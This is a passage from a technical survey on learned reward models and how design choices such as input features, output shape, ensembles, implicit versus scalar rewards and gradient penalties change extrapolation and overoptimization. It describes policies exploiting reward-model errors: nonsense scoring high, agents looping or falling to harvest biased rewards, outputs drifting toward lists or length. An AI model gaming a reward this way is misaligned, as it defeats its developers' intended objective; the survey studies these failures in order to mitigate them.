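The frozen reward model in these experiments was the same Skywork model that gave optimized nonsense an average reward of +43.78. Policies trained with it still produced answers that beat those of the original models. These policies started out writing fluent text, trained on only 51,200 sampled responses, and were penalized for moving away from their starting point. Under these conditions, the reward model's bias toward longer answers affected the result more than its far larger errors on nonsense.

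## Architectures and input features that change extrapolation

Two reward networks trained on the same data can give an unfamiliar state very different rewards if their designs differ. Design choices include the network's inputs, the form of its output, and whether to combine several networks into one score. Few experiments vary only one of these choices, so the evidence is much better for some than for others.

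### States, actions and pixels

A network that receives only the state has fewer unseen inputs than one that also receives the action. A 20-by-20 grid with four possible actions has 400 states but 1,600 state-action pairs. One visit to a cell gives a state-only network training data that applies to every action there, but gives a network that also receives the action data for only one of the four pairs.

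Leaving the action out of the input can also help a learned reward carry over to a changed environment. Take again the row of states from A to E, with an expert who walks right from A to C and stays there. A reward of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere explains this behavior. So does a reward of 1 for pressing "right" in A or B and for staying in C. If the controls for left and right are then swapped, a new agent trained on the first reward learns to press "left" and still reaches C, while an agent at A with the second reward earns 1 per step by pressing "right" and bumping into the wall forever. McKinney and colleagues cite an inverse reinforcement learning method that learns state-only rewards to separate them from the environment's rules.

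A state-only network cannot represent a penalty on actions. The true reward in HalfCheetah penalizes large actions, so McKinney and colleagues gave their HalfCheetah networks the action and the observations before and after it. Their grid networks received only the position. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for the results to show which input leads to better extrapolation.

Choosing between pixels and compact features involves a similar trade-off. Images contain cues that merely accompany reward, such as the score display in Seaquest, and a short list of features can leave them out. But the list also omits whatever its designers forgot. If it includes a cup's position but not its condition, the network gives a broken cup the same reward as an intact one in the same position, however many comparisons people supply. Straight-line extrapolation can also go further with compact features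 than with pixels.

In a fully connected network, the weights leading from a pixel that is black in every training image get no updates from the data, like those leading from an unvisited cell in the two-room grid. A convolutional network avoids part of this problem because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. Its first layers respond in much the same way when a familiar object appears in a new place, but its later layers may still fail to generalize to that position.

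Rich inputs also cause a problem for discriminators, which can often tell expert data from policy data by trivial details. *Lipschitzness is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) lists several remedies from earlier work, including a classifier on top of fixed random features, which has less capacity to overfit. None of these works trains policies on frozen rewards that differ only in whether the network saw pixels or compact features, so the case for either input rests on reasoning about mechanisms.

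### Unbounded, clipped and sigmoid rewards

A network can output its final value $z$ unchanged, clip it at a maximum, or pass it through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which lies between 0 and 1. If the agent makes a single choice, the sigmoid doesn't affect which state it prefers, because it keeps all states in the same order. Clipping also keeps the order, except that it ties all states whose values reach or exceed the maximum.

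Over many steps, the three outputs can lead to different behavior. In an earlier example, the agent earned 1 per step by staying at the best state in the data. Ten steps away was an unfamiliar state with a learned reward of 2.24 per step, and each step on the way had a learned reward of -1. With a discount factor of 0.99, converting the finished reward gives these learned returns:

| Output | Return for staying | Return for leaving | What the agent does |
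|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 100 | 193 | Leaves |
| Sigmoid | 73 | 84 | Leaves |
| Clipped at 1 | 100 | 81 | Stays |

Clipping works here because the maximum equals a reward the agent can already get. If the best covered state within reach gave a reward of only 0.5, staying would be worth 50 and the agent would leave again. Clipping would also undervalue an unfamiliar state that really is better than anything in the data. These are calculations, and training might turn out differently, for instance because clipping removes the differences in reward above the maximum that the agent could have learned from.

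### How the sign of a reward can pay for survival

A sigmoid output is never negative. In a task where episodes can end early, such a reward pays the agent for keeping the episode going, whatever state it is in. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe this problem for discriminator rewards. Standard implementations treat the end of an episode as a state with a reward of 0 forever, so the agent weighs every further step against 0. With $D$ as the probability that an input came from the expert, the common reward formulas have different built-in incentives:

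| Reward | Sign | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Never negative | Keep the episode going |
| $\log D$ | Never positive | End the episode quickly |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | Either | Depends on $D$; early in training, often to end quickly |

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first incentive with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The policy goes back to state 1 once before it finishes, so it takes the step from 1 to 2 twice in four moves. That step makes up half of both the expert's and the policy's moves, so the best discriminator gives it $D = 1/2$. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the policy's, so it gets $D = 2/3$. The step back never occurs in the expert data, so it gets $D = 0$.

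With natural logarithms, the rewards $-\log(1-D)$ are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. If the discriminator stays frozen, going back and forth forever earns about 35.

An agent can also have a reason to stay in an unfamiliar state that the discriminator classifies correctly. Suppose the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that a state outside the data came from the policy, so that $D = 0.1$. The reward there is only 0.105 per step, but an agent that stays forever collects 10.5, much more than the 1.10 for stepping to the goal.

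A reward with the opposite sign can teach a robot to fall over. If $D = 1/2$ while the robot stands, the reward $\log D$ adds up to -69 for standing forever. A fall that ends the episode at once gives a higher total, -4.6, even if the discriminator assigns it $D = 0.01$. The third formula can have the same effect early in training, when the discriminator easily detects the policy's clumsy behavior and most rewards are negative.

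If the reward has the right sign, an agent can perform fairly well even when the reward network has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a discriminator that returned 0.5 for every input, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step. It reached about a third of the expert's return, more than an agent that imitated the expert's actions directly. A good imitation score is therefore weak evidence about the learned reward on tasks that mostly require staying upright.

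Their remedy is to learn the reward of the ending as well. They add a special state $s_{\text{end}}$ that follows the last step $T$, with one input that marks it and all other inputs set to zero. The discriminator sees this state in both expert and policy data. The return from the last step becomes

$$r(s_T, a_T) + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-T}\, r(s_{\text{end}})$$

The learned reward of the ending drops if the policy falls more often than the expert, because the ending is then more common in the policy's data, and rises if the expert finishes sooner.

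Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another as fast as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and no learned ending, the agent failed completely. With their full method, which uses the third reward formula, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. They also ran the third formula with and without the learned ending, and report that agents need the learned ending to avoid ending episodes early. The discriminator kept learning in all these runs, so they do not show how a frozen reward with a learned ending would behave on unfamiliar states.

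### Why ensembles lower some peaks and leave others

Averaging several networks lowers spurious peaks if the networks make their errors in different places. Suppose each of $k$ networks has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ on an unfamiliar input, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

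More networks shrink only the second term. Taking the minimum instead of the mean is more cautious, because a single network that scores the input low is enough to lower the result. On familiar inputs the networks agree, so the minimum costs little there. For normal errors with $\sigma = 1$, this is the typical highest error among 1,000 unfamiliar inputs:

| Score | Independent networks | Correlation of 0.9 |
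|---|---|---|
| One network | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mean of five | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Minimum of five | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The networks in the two-room grid were close to the middle column, but reward models for language are probably closer to the right-hand column. They usually start from the same pretrained model, whose hidden representations largely determine which training responses an unseen response resembles. For the extreme case where these representations stay fixed, Razin and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that training turns a linear output layer toward the same direction from any starting weights, provided the layer can rank all training pairs correctly. Networks that differ only in those starting weights then rank unseen responses almost identically.

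*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles with the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the training data for proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. The five proxies in each ensemble had the same pretraining and data but differed in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The researchers compared the mean of the proxies' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

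With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score over single proxies by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score never fell when the ensemble used the minimum of its networks' scores or a variance penalty, but it fell with the mean when the labels were noisy. An error of 10 in one of five networks still adds 2 to their mean, so a policy can gain from it. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on noisy proxies, the variance among the five networks' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 with the mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty.

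Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Single proxies needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with real annotations. They compared ensembles of five networks from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one run. They first fixed each network's zero point with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, so that a minimum or median of the networks' rewards would be meaningful.

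On a summarization task, the largest networks picked the best of several responses, and a still larger reward model compared the chosen response with the starting policy's output. Responses picked by single networks won 85.3% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that averaged five networks with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles that averaged five with different pretraining. The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the networks, so it may have shared some of their errors. Ratings from a general language model without that training also favored the ensembles, but they more often showed reinforcement learning making the outputs worse as the policy moved away from its starting point.

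Ensemble members pretrained with different seeds still shared some errors, and they had the same architecture and learned from the same human data. In the comparisons for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning on an ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long when the reward measured summary quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it measured factual accuracy. All members scored these changes higher, so no way of combining their scores would have revealed the problem.

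Besides using different labels, the two studies evaluated policies at different points in training. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during a training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty weight. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy partway through a run may not yet have the highest learned reward possible at its distance from the starting policy, so tracking a run can understate how far an optimizer could raise that reward.

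Ensembles need less compute when their members share most of their weights. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a 1.3-billion-parameter model with three linear output layers led to gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. This fits the idea that separately trained copies of one pretrained model are not very diverse either. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles helped more when each member had its own small set of added weights inside the network (LoRA) than when members differed only in their output layers.

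### How a language model computes the reward

Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward network. The trained model $\pi$ still defines an implicit reward through its probabilities and those of a reference model:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Unlike an implicit reward model, an explicit one applies a linear output layer, or scalar head, to the hidden representation of the prompt and response. This difference explains why the implicit models that Razin and colleagues tested usually ranked paraphrases in the wrong order.

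Suppose people prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", and the hidden representations stay fixed during training. Training then changes only the output weights for these two words, so the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" shift by the same amount and remain equal. A scalar head raises "Sure" above "Nope" if the representation of "Sure" is closer to that of "Yes". In longer responses, different words can fill the same position, so making one phrasing more probable can make another phrasing with the same meaning less probable, which reverses the ranking.

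Razin and colleagues compared the two designs on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss for both. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Training data | Test pairs | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
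| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit reward did ten points better when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, both designs performed close to chance on chat and code, so neither guarantees useful rewards in a new domain.

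Other researchers had suggested that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, where an answer is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognized correct routes in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it produced no correct routes.

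The scalar head also gave larger differences in reward between responses, which earlier work links to faster reinforcement learning. But faster learning is not an advantage where the reward is wrong, and the experiment measured only accuracy on fixed pairs. A scalar head does not prevent extreme scores either. Many language models normalize the last hidden representation, which caps the head's output, but the reward of +43.78 for optimized nonsense suggests that the cap can be far above the reward of any real answer.

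A generative reward model is a language model prompted with the question of whether a response is good, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about scalar heads also hold for this design. Its output lies between 0 and 1, like that of a sigmoid. The comparison again uses fixed pairs, so it doesn't show which design works better when a policy is trained on it.

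### Preserving what the language model learned

A scalar head normally starts with random weights. The first updates therefore push the hidden representations in partly arbitrary directions, which can damage knowledge from pretraining that the reward model needs for unfamiliar text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-generation layer and train it alongside the scalar head:

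$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

The two layers share the same hidden representations. The most stable of three versions of $L_{\text{text}}$ trains the model to give the preferred responses a high probability, so it needs no extra data.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 comparisons and again on 40,000. Besides new comparisons from the same source, they used two other sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with the larger training set, then with the smaller one:

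| Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen representations | 63.8, 63.9 | 66.4, 68.6 | 69.5, 68.2 |
| Standard training | 72.1, 68.8 | 73.4, 70.3 | 71.2, 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8, 69.9 | 76.8, 72.2 | 73.7, 71.1 |
| With the text-generation loss | 73.2, 71.5 | 79.8, 78.7 | 73.4, 73.0 |

The new loss helped more on the unfamiliar sets than on the familiar one, and more when there was less training data. Freezing the representations gave the worst results, and training on ten times as many comparisons did not improve the frozen model's accuracy on data from the same source. The representations apparently have to adapt to the task without changing too much. With the larger training set, the ensemble did slightly better than the new loss on MT-Bench, but it requires three networks.

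Yang and colleagues derive their loss from a problem in which the reward model trains against a policy that seeks high learned reward. The derivation ties the policy to the reward model mathematically, but the practical method drops this tie and gives the two layers separate weights, so it has no guarantee against such a policy. Yang and colleagues do report less overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, measured with a gold reward model.

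### Where size helps

Larger reward networks are more accurate on data like their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that accuracy on the summarization task rose from 65.8% with 220 million parameters to 71.4% with 3 billion. Coste and colleagues found that larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and that ensembles raised the scores further even at 1.3 billion parameters, almost the size of the policy. Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies are more robust, and the larger Skywork process reward model was more resistant than the smaller one. But policies learned more slowly from the largest proxies, so Coste and colleagues had to double the training steps for them. Comparing reward models after the same number of steps could therefore make a large one look more robust than it is.

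Eisenstein and colleagues found that networks from different pretraining runs disagreed, even when the networks were larger. A discriminator with more capacity may provide a worse reward because it overfits more easily. Coste and colleagues saw little improvement from enlarging an ensemble beyond four or five members.

| Choice | Effect | Setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-only input | Fewer unseen inputs, but no action costs | Grid examples | Weak: no controlled comparison |
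| Compact features instead of pixels | Fewer accidental cues, but possible omissions | Games and robots | Weak: arguments from mechanism |
| Clipped reward | Can remove the gain from leaving the data | Worked example | Weak: calculation only |
| Sigmoid reward | Keeps the order of states and limits differences | Worked example | Weak: calculation only |
| Learned reward for the ending | Removes built-in pay for surviving or stopping | Simulated robots; Kostrikov and colleagues | Good for this bias; untested with frozen rewards |
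| Minimum or variance penalty across an ensemble | Less overoptimization than with one network | Labels from a gold model; Coste and colleagues | Moderate: depends on a stand-in for people |
| Different pretraining seeds in an ensemble | Better choices, but some shared errors remain | Chat and summaries; Eisenstein and colleagues | Good: several tasks, sizes and two judges |
| Scalar head instead of implicit reward | Better on new wording, sometimes worse in new domains | Six language models; Razin and colleagues | Good for ranking fixed pairs |
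| Generative instead of scalar reward | Similar advantage over implicit rewards | Language models; Razin and colleagues | Limited: fixed pairs only |
| Text-generation loss on hidden states | Higher accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons | Chat; Yang and colleagues | Moderate: fluent text, gold model for optimization |
| Larger reward network | Higher accuracy and less overoptimization | Language models | Good near the data; shared errors remain |

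## Lipschitz constraints and gradient penalties

Designers can also limit how steeply a reward network's output may change between inputs. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\hat r(x) - \hat r(x')| \le K\, d(x, x')$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs. The smallest $K$ for which this holds is the network's Lipschitz constant.

### How far the bound reaches

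If $x_i$ is the training input nearest to an off-support input $x$, the definition gives

$$\hat r(x) \le \hat r(x_i) + K\, d(x, x_i)$$

The reward of $x$ therefore exceeds that of the nearest data point by at most $K$ times the distance between them. With $K = 1$, the reward can be 5 higher than the nearest data point's only at a distance of 5 or more, so it cannot have a tall, narrow peak just outside the data. The inequality also holds for every other training input, and a more distant input with a low reward may give a tighter limit.

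In the one-dimensional task with the true reward $3 - |x - 3|$ and data up to $x = 2$, the reward rises with a slope of 1 throughout the data, so a network needs $K \ge 1$ to fit it. With $K = 1$, the learned reward at $x = 10$ can lie anywhere between $2 - 8 = -6$ and $2 + 8 = 10$. This range includes the true value of $-4$, but also the value of 10 predicted by a network that continues the line. That network satisfies the constraint, so the agent still goes to $x = 10$.

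A Lipschitz constraint limits the size of an error but not its direction. If the network has Lipschitz constant $K$, the true reward has Lipschitz constant $L$, and the network is correct on the data, then its error at $x$ is at most $(K + L)\,d(x, x_i)$ for any training point $x_i$. At $x = 10$ this bound is 16, and the line's actual error is 14.

A smaller $K$ reduces the error outside the data but worsens the fit to the data. With $K = 0.5$, the best fit under squared error is $1 + 0.5(x - 1)$. It predicts 0.5 instead of 0 at $x = 0$, 1.5 instead of 2 at $x = 2$, and 5.5 at $x = 10$. The overestimate at $x = 10$ falls from 14 to 9.5, but the agent goes to the same place because the learned reward still increases with $x$.

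$K$ also means little without the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 10 divides the Lipschitz constant by 10 and leaves the best policy unchanged. Blondé and colleagues propose multiplying the learned reward by a factor between 0 and 1 to make it smoother. A factor that is the same at every step cannot change which states the agent prefers.

The bound is more useful when all inputs are close together. In the two-room grid of McKinney and colleagues, the input is a list of 400 numbers with a single 1, so any two cells are $\sqrt 2$ apart. If the covered cells have learned rewards from -1 to 10, the smallest constant that allows this is $K = 11/\sqrt 2 \approx 7.8$, and an unvisited cell can then receive at most $-1 + 11 = 10$. This rules out the error that misled the relearners, in which an unvisited cell scored higher than the best covered one. This is only a calculation, and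 a larger $K$ would allow such errors again.

### Gradient penalties and spectral normalization

The steepness of a differentiable function at a point is the length of its gradient there. A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss $L_D$ that pushes this length toward a target $k$:

$$L = L_D + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \zeta}\left[\left(\|\nabla_x D(x)\| - k\right)^2\right]$$

The distribution $\zeta$ determines where the penalty applies. Blondé and colleagues compare three choices, two of which come from generative adversarial networks, where a discriminator trains an image generator. They introduced the other, NAGARD, themselves. Here $x_E$ is an expert input, $x_\pi$ an input from the policy, and $\epsilon$ random noise:

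| Penalty | Where it applies | Needs policy samples |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | $u\,x_E + (1-u)\,x_\pi$, with $u$ random between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| DRAGAN | $x_E + \epsilon$ | No |
| NAGARD | $x_\pi + \epsilon$ | Yes |

All three use $k = 1$ and usually $\lambda = 10$. The formula also penalizes gradient norms below $k$, which a Lipschitz constraint does not require. A one-sided version penalizes only $\max(0, \|\nabla_x D(x)\| - k)^2$, and Blondé and colleagues found that it performed about the same.

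DRAGAN's points are farther from the data than the formula suggests. The noise has a variance of 10 in each coordinate, although the observations lie between -5 and 5. For a simulated humanoid, whose state and action together have 393 coordinates, the noise typically moves a point by $\sqrt{3930} \approx 63$. Without noise, the penalty would apply only at the expert data points and leave the steepness between them unconstrained.

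Spectral normalization changes the weights instead of the loss. It divides each weight matrix $W_l$ by $\sigma(W_l)$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1, as with ReLU, a network with $m$ layers satisfies

$$K \le \prod_{l=1}^{m} \sigma(W_l)$$

After normalization every factor is 1, so $K$ is at most 1. This limit holds for every input, including those far from the data. It can be stricter than intended, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction, so the actual constant may be well below the product.

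A gradient penalty gives no such guarantee. Suppose it applies only between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ in the one-dimensional task. A ReLU network can have a slope of 1 there, bend at $x = 2.1$ and continue with a slope of 10. The penalty is still zero, but the reward at $x = 10$ is about 81, whereas a spectrally normalized network's reward there could not exceed 10.

But a gradient penalty on covered inputs can shrink weights that the ordinary loss never updates, such as those leading from an unvisited cell in the two-room grid. The gradient at a visited cell includes the derivative with respect to the unvisited cell's input, which depends on those weights even when the input is 0. The same applies to weights from pixels that are black in every training image.

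### When there are no policy samples

WGAN-GP applies its gradient penalty along line segments between demonstrations and policy samples. In the offline setting there are no policy samples, so substitutes must come from other recordings or a learned model of the environment. The penalty then covers the space between these substitutes and the demonstrations. If the demonstrations lie near $x = 2$ and the other recordings near $x = 0$, no penalty applies beyond 2, where the later policy will go.

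Neither DRAGAN nor spectral normalization needs policy samples. DRAGAN needs only the demonstrations, but it covers a region around them whose size the designers have to choose without knowing how far the policy will travel. Spectral normalization applies to all states but still allows the straight line to 10.

A grid-world experiment in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) suggests that smoothing can remove useful structure from a reward. The demonstrations came from groups of experts who took different routes to the right, toward a goal. Maximum-entropy learning without regularization produced a reward that overfitted to the recorded routes. A penalty on the spectral norm of the weights made the reward simpler, but also removed its rise from left to right, which reflected what the experts had in common.

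### Smooth rewards for six simulated robots

The main experimental evidence for gradient penalties comes from Blondé and colleagues. They trained agents on six simulated robots, from an inverted double pendulum with 12 state and action coordinates to a humanoid with 393. The other four were Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each agent received at most ten expert demonstrations, and the researchers kept only every twentieth step, which left at most about 500 steps in total. The agent learned off-policy, meaning from a store of its past experience, while the discriminator trained alongside it.

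Without a gradient penalty, the agents collected almost no true reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly, and adding random variation to the expert labels helped much more, but the agents remained far below the expert. With the penalty, they came close to expert performance, and the gain was large in every environment except the pendulum. Adding the other two methods to the penalty made little difference.

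Blondé and colleagues attribute the failures to narrow peaks in the reward at the expert data, where the discriminator overfits. Bootstrapping copies these peaks into the action values, and the policy then overfits to those values. Consistent with this explanation, agents that learned without bootstrapping, using only their current policy's experience, reached top performance even without a penalty. They got there faster without the penalty on Ant and HalfCheetah, but faster with it on Hopper, Walker2d and the humanoid.

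On this account, the penalty mainly helps an agent reach the expert's behavior. It removes peaks in the reward on the data, but an agent trained on a frozen reward goes wrong by pursuing peaks elsewhere. The only frozen reward in the comparison, random expert distillation, had no gradient penalty. Agents trained on it stopped improving in every environment and only stayed upright until the time limit.

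All three penalties closed most of the gap in almost every environment, but WGAN-GP generally gave the highest and steadiest returns. Blondé and colleagues suggest that it creates a reward that rises gradually from the agent's behavior to the expert's, and that the region where it applies shrinks as the two come closer. DRAGAN and NAGARD performed almost the same, probably because their noise was large enough for their regions to overlap. A target of $k = 0$ worked badly unless the penalty's weight was very small.

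The researchers also checked whether agents actually encountered a smooth discriminator. For each state and action during evaluation, they computed

$$v = \exp\left(-\max\left(0,\ \|\nabla_x D(x)\| - k\right)^2\right)$$

which is 1 if the gradient respects the limit and approaches 0 as it gets steeper. At $k = 1$, a value of 0.5 corresponds to a gradient of about 1.8. The values were near 1 with WGAN-GP and near 0 without a penalty. With DRAGAN and NAGARD they settled between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the robot. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10 in factors of ten, $v$ rose at every step and reached 1 on all robots.

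Settings with a higher $v$ also had higher returns, so satisfying the constraint predicted performance well. The comparison does not prove that smoothness caused the higher returns, because each setting changed the discriminator in other ways too. It also covers only states visited by the policy that trained with the discriminator.

There is a further gap between the constraint and the reward. The penalty limits the gradient of $D$, but the agent received $-\log(1 - D)$, whose gradient is

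$$\|\nabla_x \hat r\| = \frac{\|\nabla_x D\|}{1 - D}$$

If $D$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the reward's slope can still reach 2 at $D = 0.5$ and 100 at $D = 0.99$. Over a distance of 0.49, $D$ can rise from 0.5 to 0.99 and the reward from 0.69 to 4.61. The limit therefore constrains the reward least where the discriminator assigns the highest probability to the expert. Blondé and colleagues argue that $D$ stays well below 1 on the agent's behavior during joint training because the discriminator keeps learning to distinguish that behavior from the expert's. Once the reward is frozen, nothing prevents a new agent from finding states with $D$ near 1.

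### From a smooth reward to a smooth value function

Blondé and colleagues also ask how smooth the action values are if the reward has a Lipschitz constant of $\delta$. They consider an environment and policy without randomness. Let $A$ limit how strongly the next state responds to a change in the current state and action, and $B$ how strongly the policy's action responds to a change in the state. Their bound for an endless task is

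$$\|\nabla Q\| \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma^2 C}}, \qquad C = A^2\max(1, B^2), \qquad \gamma^2 C < 1$$

The bound is wrong as stated. The proof replaces the squared length of a sum of gradients with the sum of their squared lengths, which can be much smaller when the gradients point in the same direction. Suppose the state is a single number $s$ that never changes, the policy always takes the same action, and the reward is $\delta s$. Then $C = 1$ and $Q = \delta s/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the slope of $Q$ is $100\delta$, but the bound is only about $7\delta$.

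The triangle inequality gives a valid replacement:

$$\|\nabla Q\| \le \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma A\sqrt{1 + B^2}} \qquad \text{if } \gamma A\sqrt{1 + B^2} < 1$$

In the example, this is exactly $100\delta$. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (2022) bounds the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action by an expression with a similar denominator. It penalizes the gradient of the action-value network and does not change the reward.

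The qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. A smooth reward leads to smooth values if the environment does not amplify small differences between states too much. If it does, the values can become extremely steep, an effect Blondé and colleagues call compounding variations. For example, if the difference between two states grows by 10% per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the slope of the return over 100 steps can be more than 50,000 times that of the reward.

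In the robot experiments, agents without a penalty on the discriminator failed even though $Q$ was smoothed directly. All agents added noise to the actions in the training targets, which Blondé and colleagues show is similar to a gradient penalty on $Q$ with respect to the action.

### A larger comparison of regularizers

Blondé and colleagues call the constraint necessary in their computational setting. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested how far this holds by training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Five tasks used simulated walking or running robots, and five used a robot hand that had to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The demonstrations came from humans in two of the hand tasks and from trained agents in the other eight tasks.

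Spectral normalization performed best overall. The gradient penalty was slightly worse, on par with dropout and weight decay, neither of which directly limits the gradient. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay shrinks the weights. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, agents did very well with no explicit regularizer once the other settings were tuned. Regularization mattered more on the humanoid and the robot hand, and more with human demonstrations than with artificial ones.

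The discriminator's learning rate explains part of the disagreement. Without a regularizer, its best learning rate was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. Training the discriminator this slowly probably acts as a regularizer. Orsini and colleagues also note that Blondé and colleagues compared results under a single configuration, while Orsini's study searched over many.

Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. This explanation fits the results but weakens the case for gradient penalties in particular, since a designer could get much of the benefit from these more ordinary methods. Spectral normalization barely helped in one study and ranked first in the other, which shows how much a ranking of regularizers depends on the remaining settings.

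Both studies measured the true return of the agent trained alongside the discriminator. Neither froze the regularized discriminator and trained a new agent on it. McKinney and colleagues found that the original agent's return can be high even when the learned reward is bad for training a new one. There is strong evidence that smooth discriminators train good imitators, but it does not show that their rewards are accurate outside the training data.

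### Penalizing the policy gradient

A gradient penalty can also leave the reward network as it is and change how the policy trains on it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\hat r(y)\right] - \lambda\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\phi$ are the policy's parameters and $J(\phi)$ is its expected learned reward. The gradient here is taken with respect to the policy's parameters, not the reward network's input. It measures how quickly the average reward changes when the policy changes. To estimate the penalty's effect, the researchers compute this gradient, shift the parameters slightly along it, and compute it again.

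One argument for the penalty is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the learned reward, where a small change to the response would remove most of the reward. The penalty steers training toward flatter maxima. Two propositions connect flatness with accuracy. Both apply to continuous actions and a policy that adds normally distributed noise $Z$ of fixed size to a mean action.

Proposition 3.3 starts from a maximum where small parameter changes lower the expected learned reward by at most $m$. Let $D$ be the corresponding radius in the space of actions, and suppose the slope of the learned reward changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The slope at the mean action is then at most

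$$G = \frac{m}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

Call two actions a sharp pair if they are at most $\delta$ apart but their learned rewards differ by more than $h$. If $h/\delta > G$, two actions sampled from the policy form a sharp pair with a probability of at most

$$2\,P\left(\|Z\| > \frac{h/\delta - G}{\beta}\right)$$

A flatter maximum has a smaller $m$ and so makes sharp pairs less likely.

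Proposition 3.4 assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ and that $h > L\delta$. A sharp pair must then involve an error, because the true rewards cannot differ that much. If $p$ is the probability of a sharp pair, the Bradley-Terry loss of the learned reward on the policy's own actions exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\left(\sigma(h) - \sigma(L\delta)\right)^2 p$$

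with $\sigma$ the logistic function. For $L\delta = 1$, $h = 4$ and $p = 10\%$, this is about 0.013.

Under these propositions, a reward without sharp pairs can still be inaccurate. In the one-dimensional task, with the position as the action, the learned reward that continues the line has a slope of 1. This equals the true reward's Lipschitz constant, so the learned reward has no sharp pairs and the lower bound on its excess loss is zero. It still predicts almost with certainty that people prefer $x = 10$ to $x = 2$. A network that levels off at 4 is nearly flat at $x = 10$, where the true reward is -4.

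Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They warn that if the learned reward has flat but wrong maxima, a small gradient could be falsely reassuring and their penalty could even cause exploitation. They did not observe this in their experiments.

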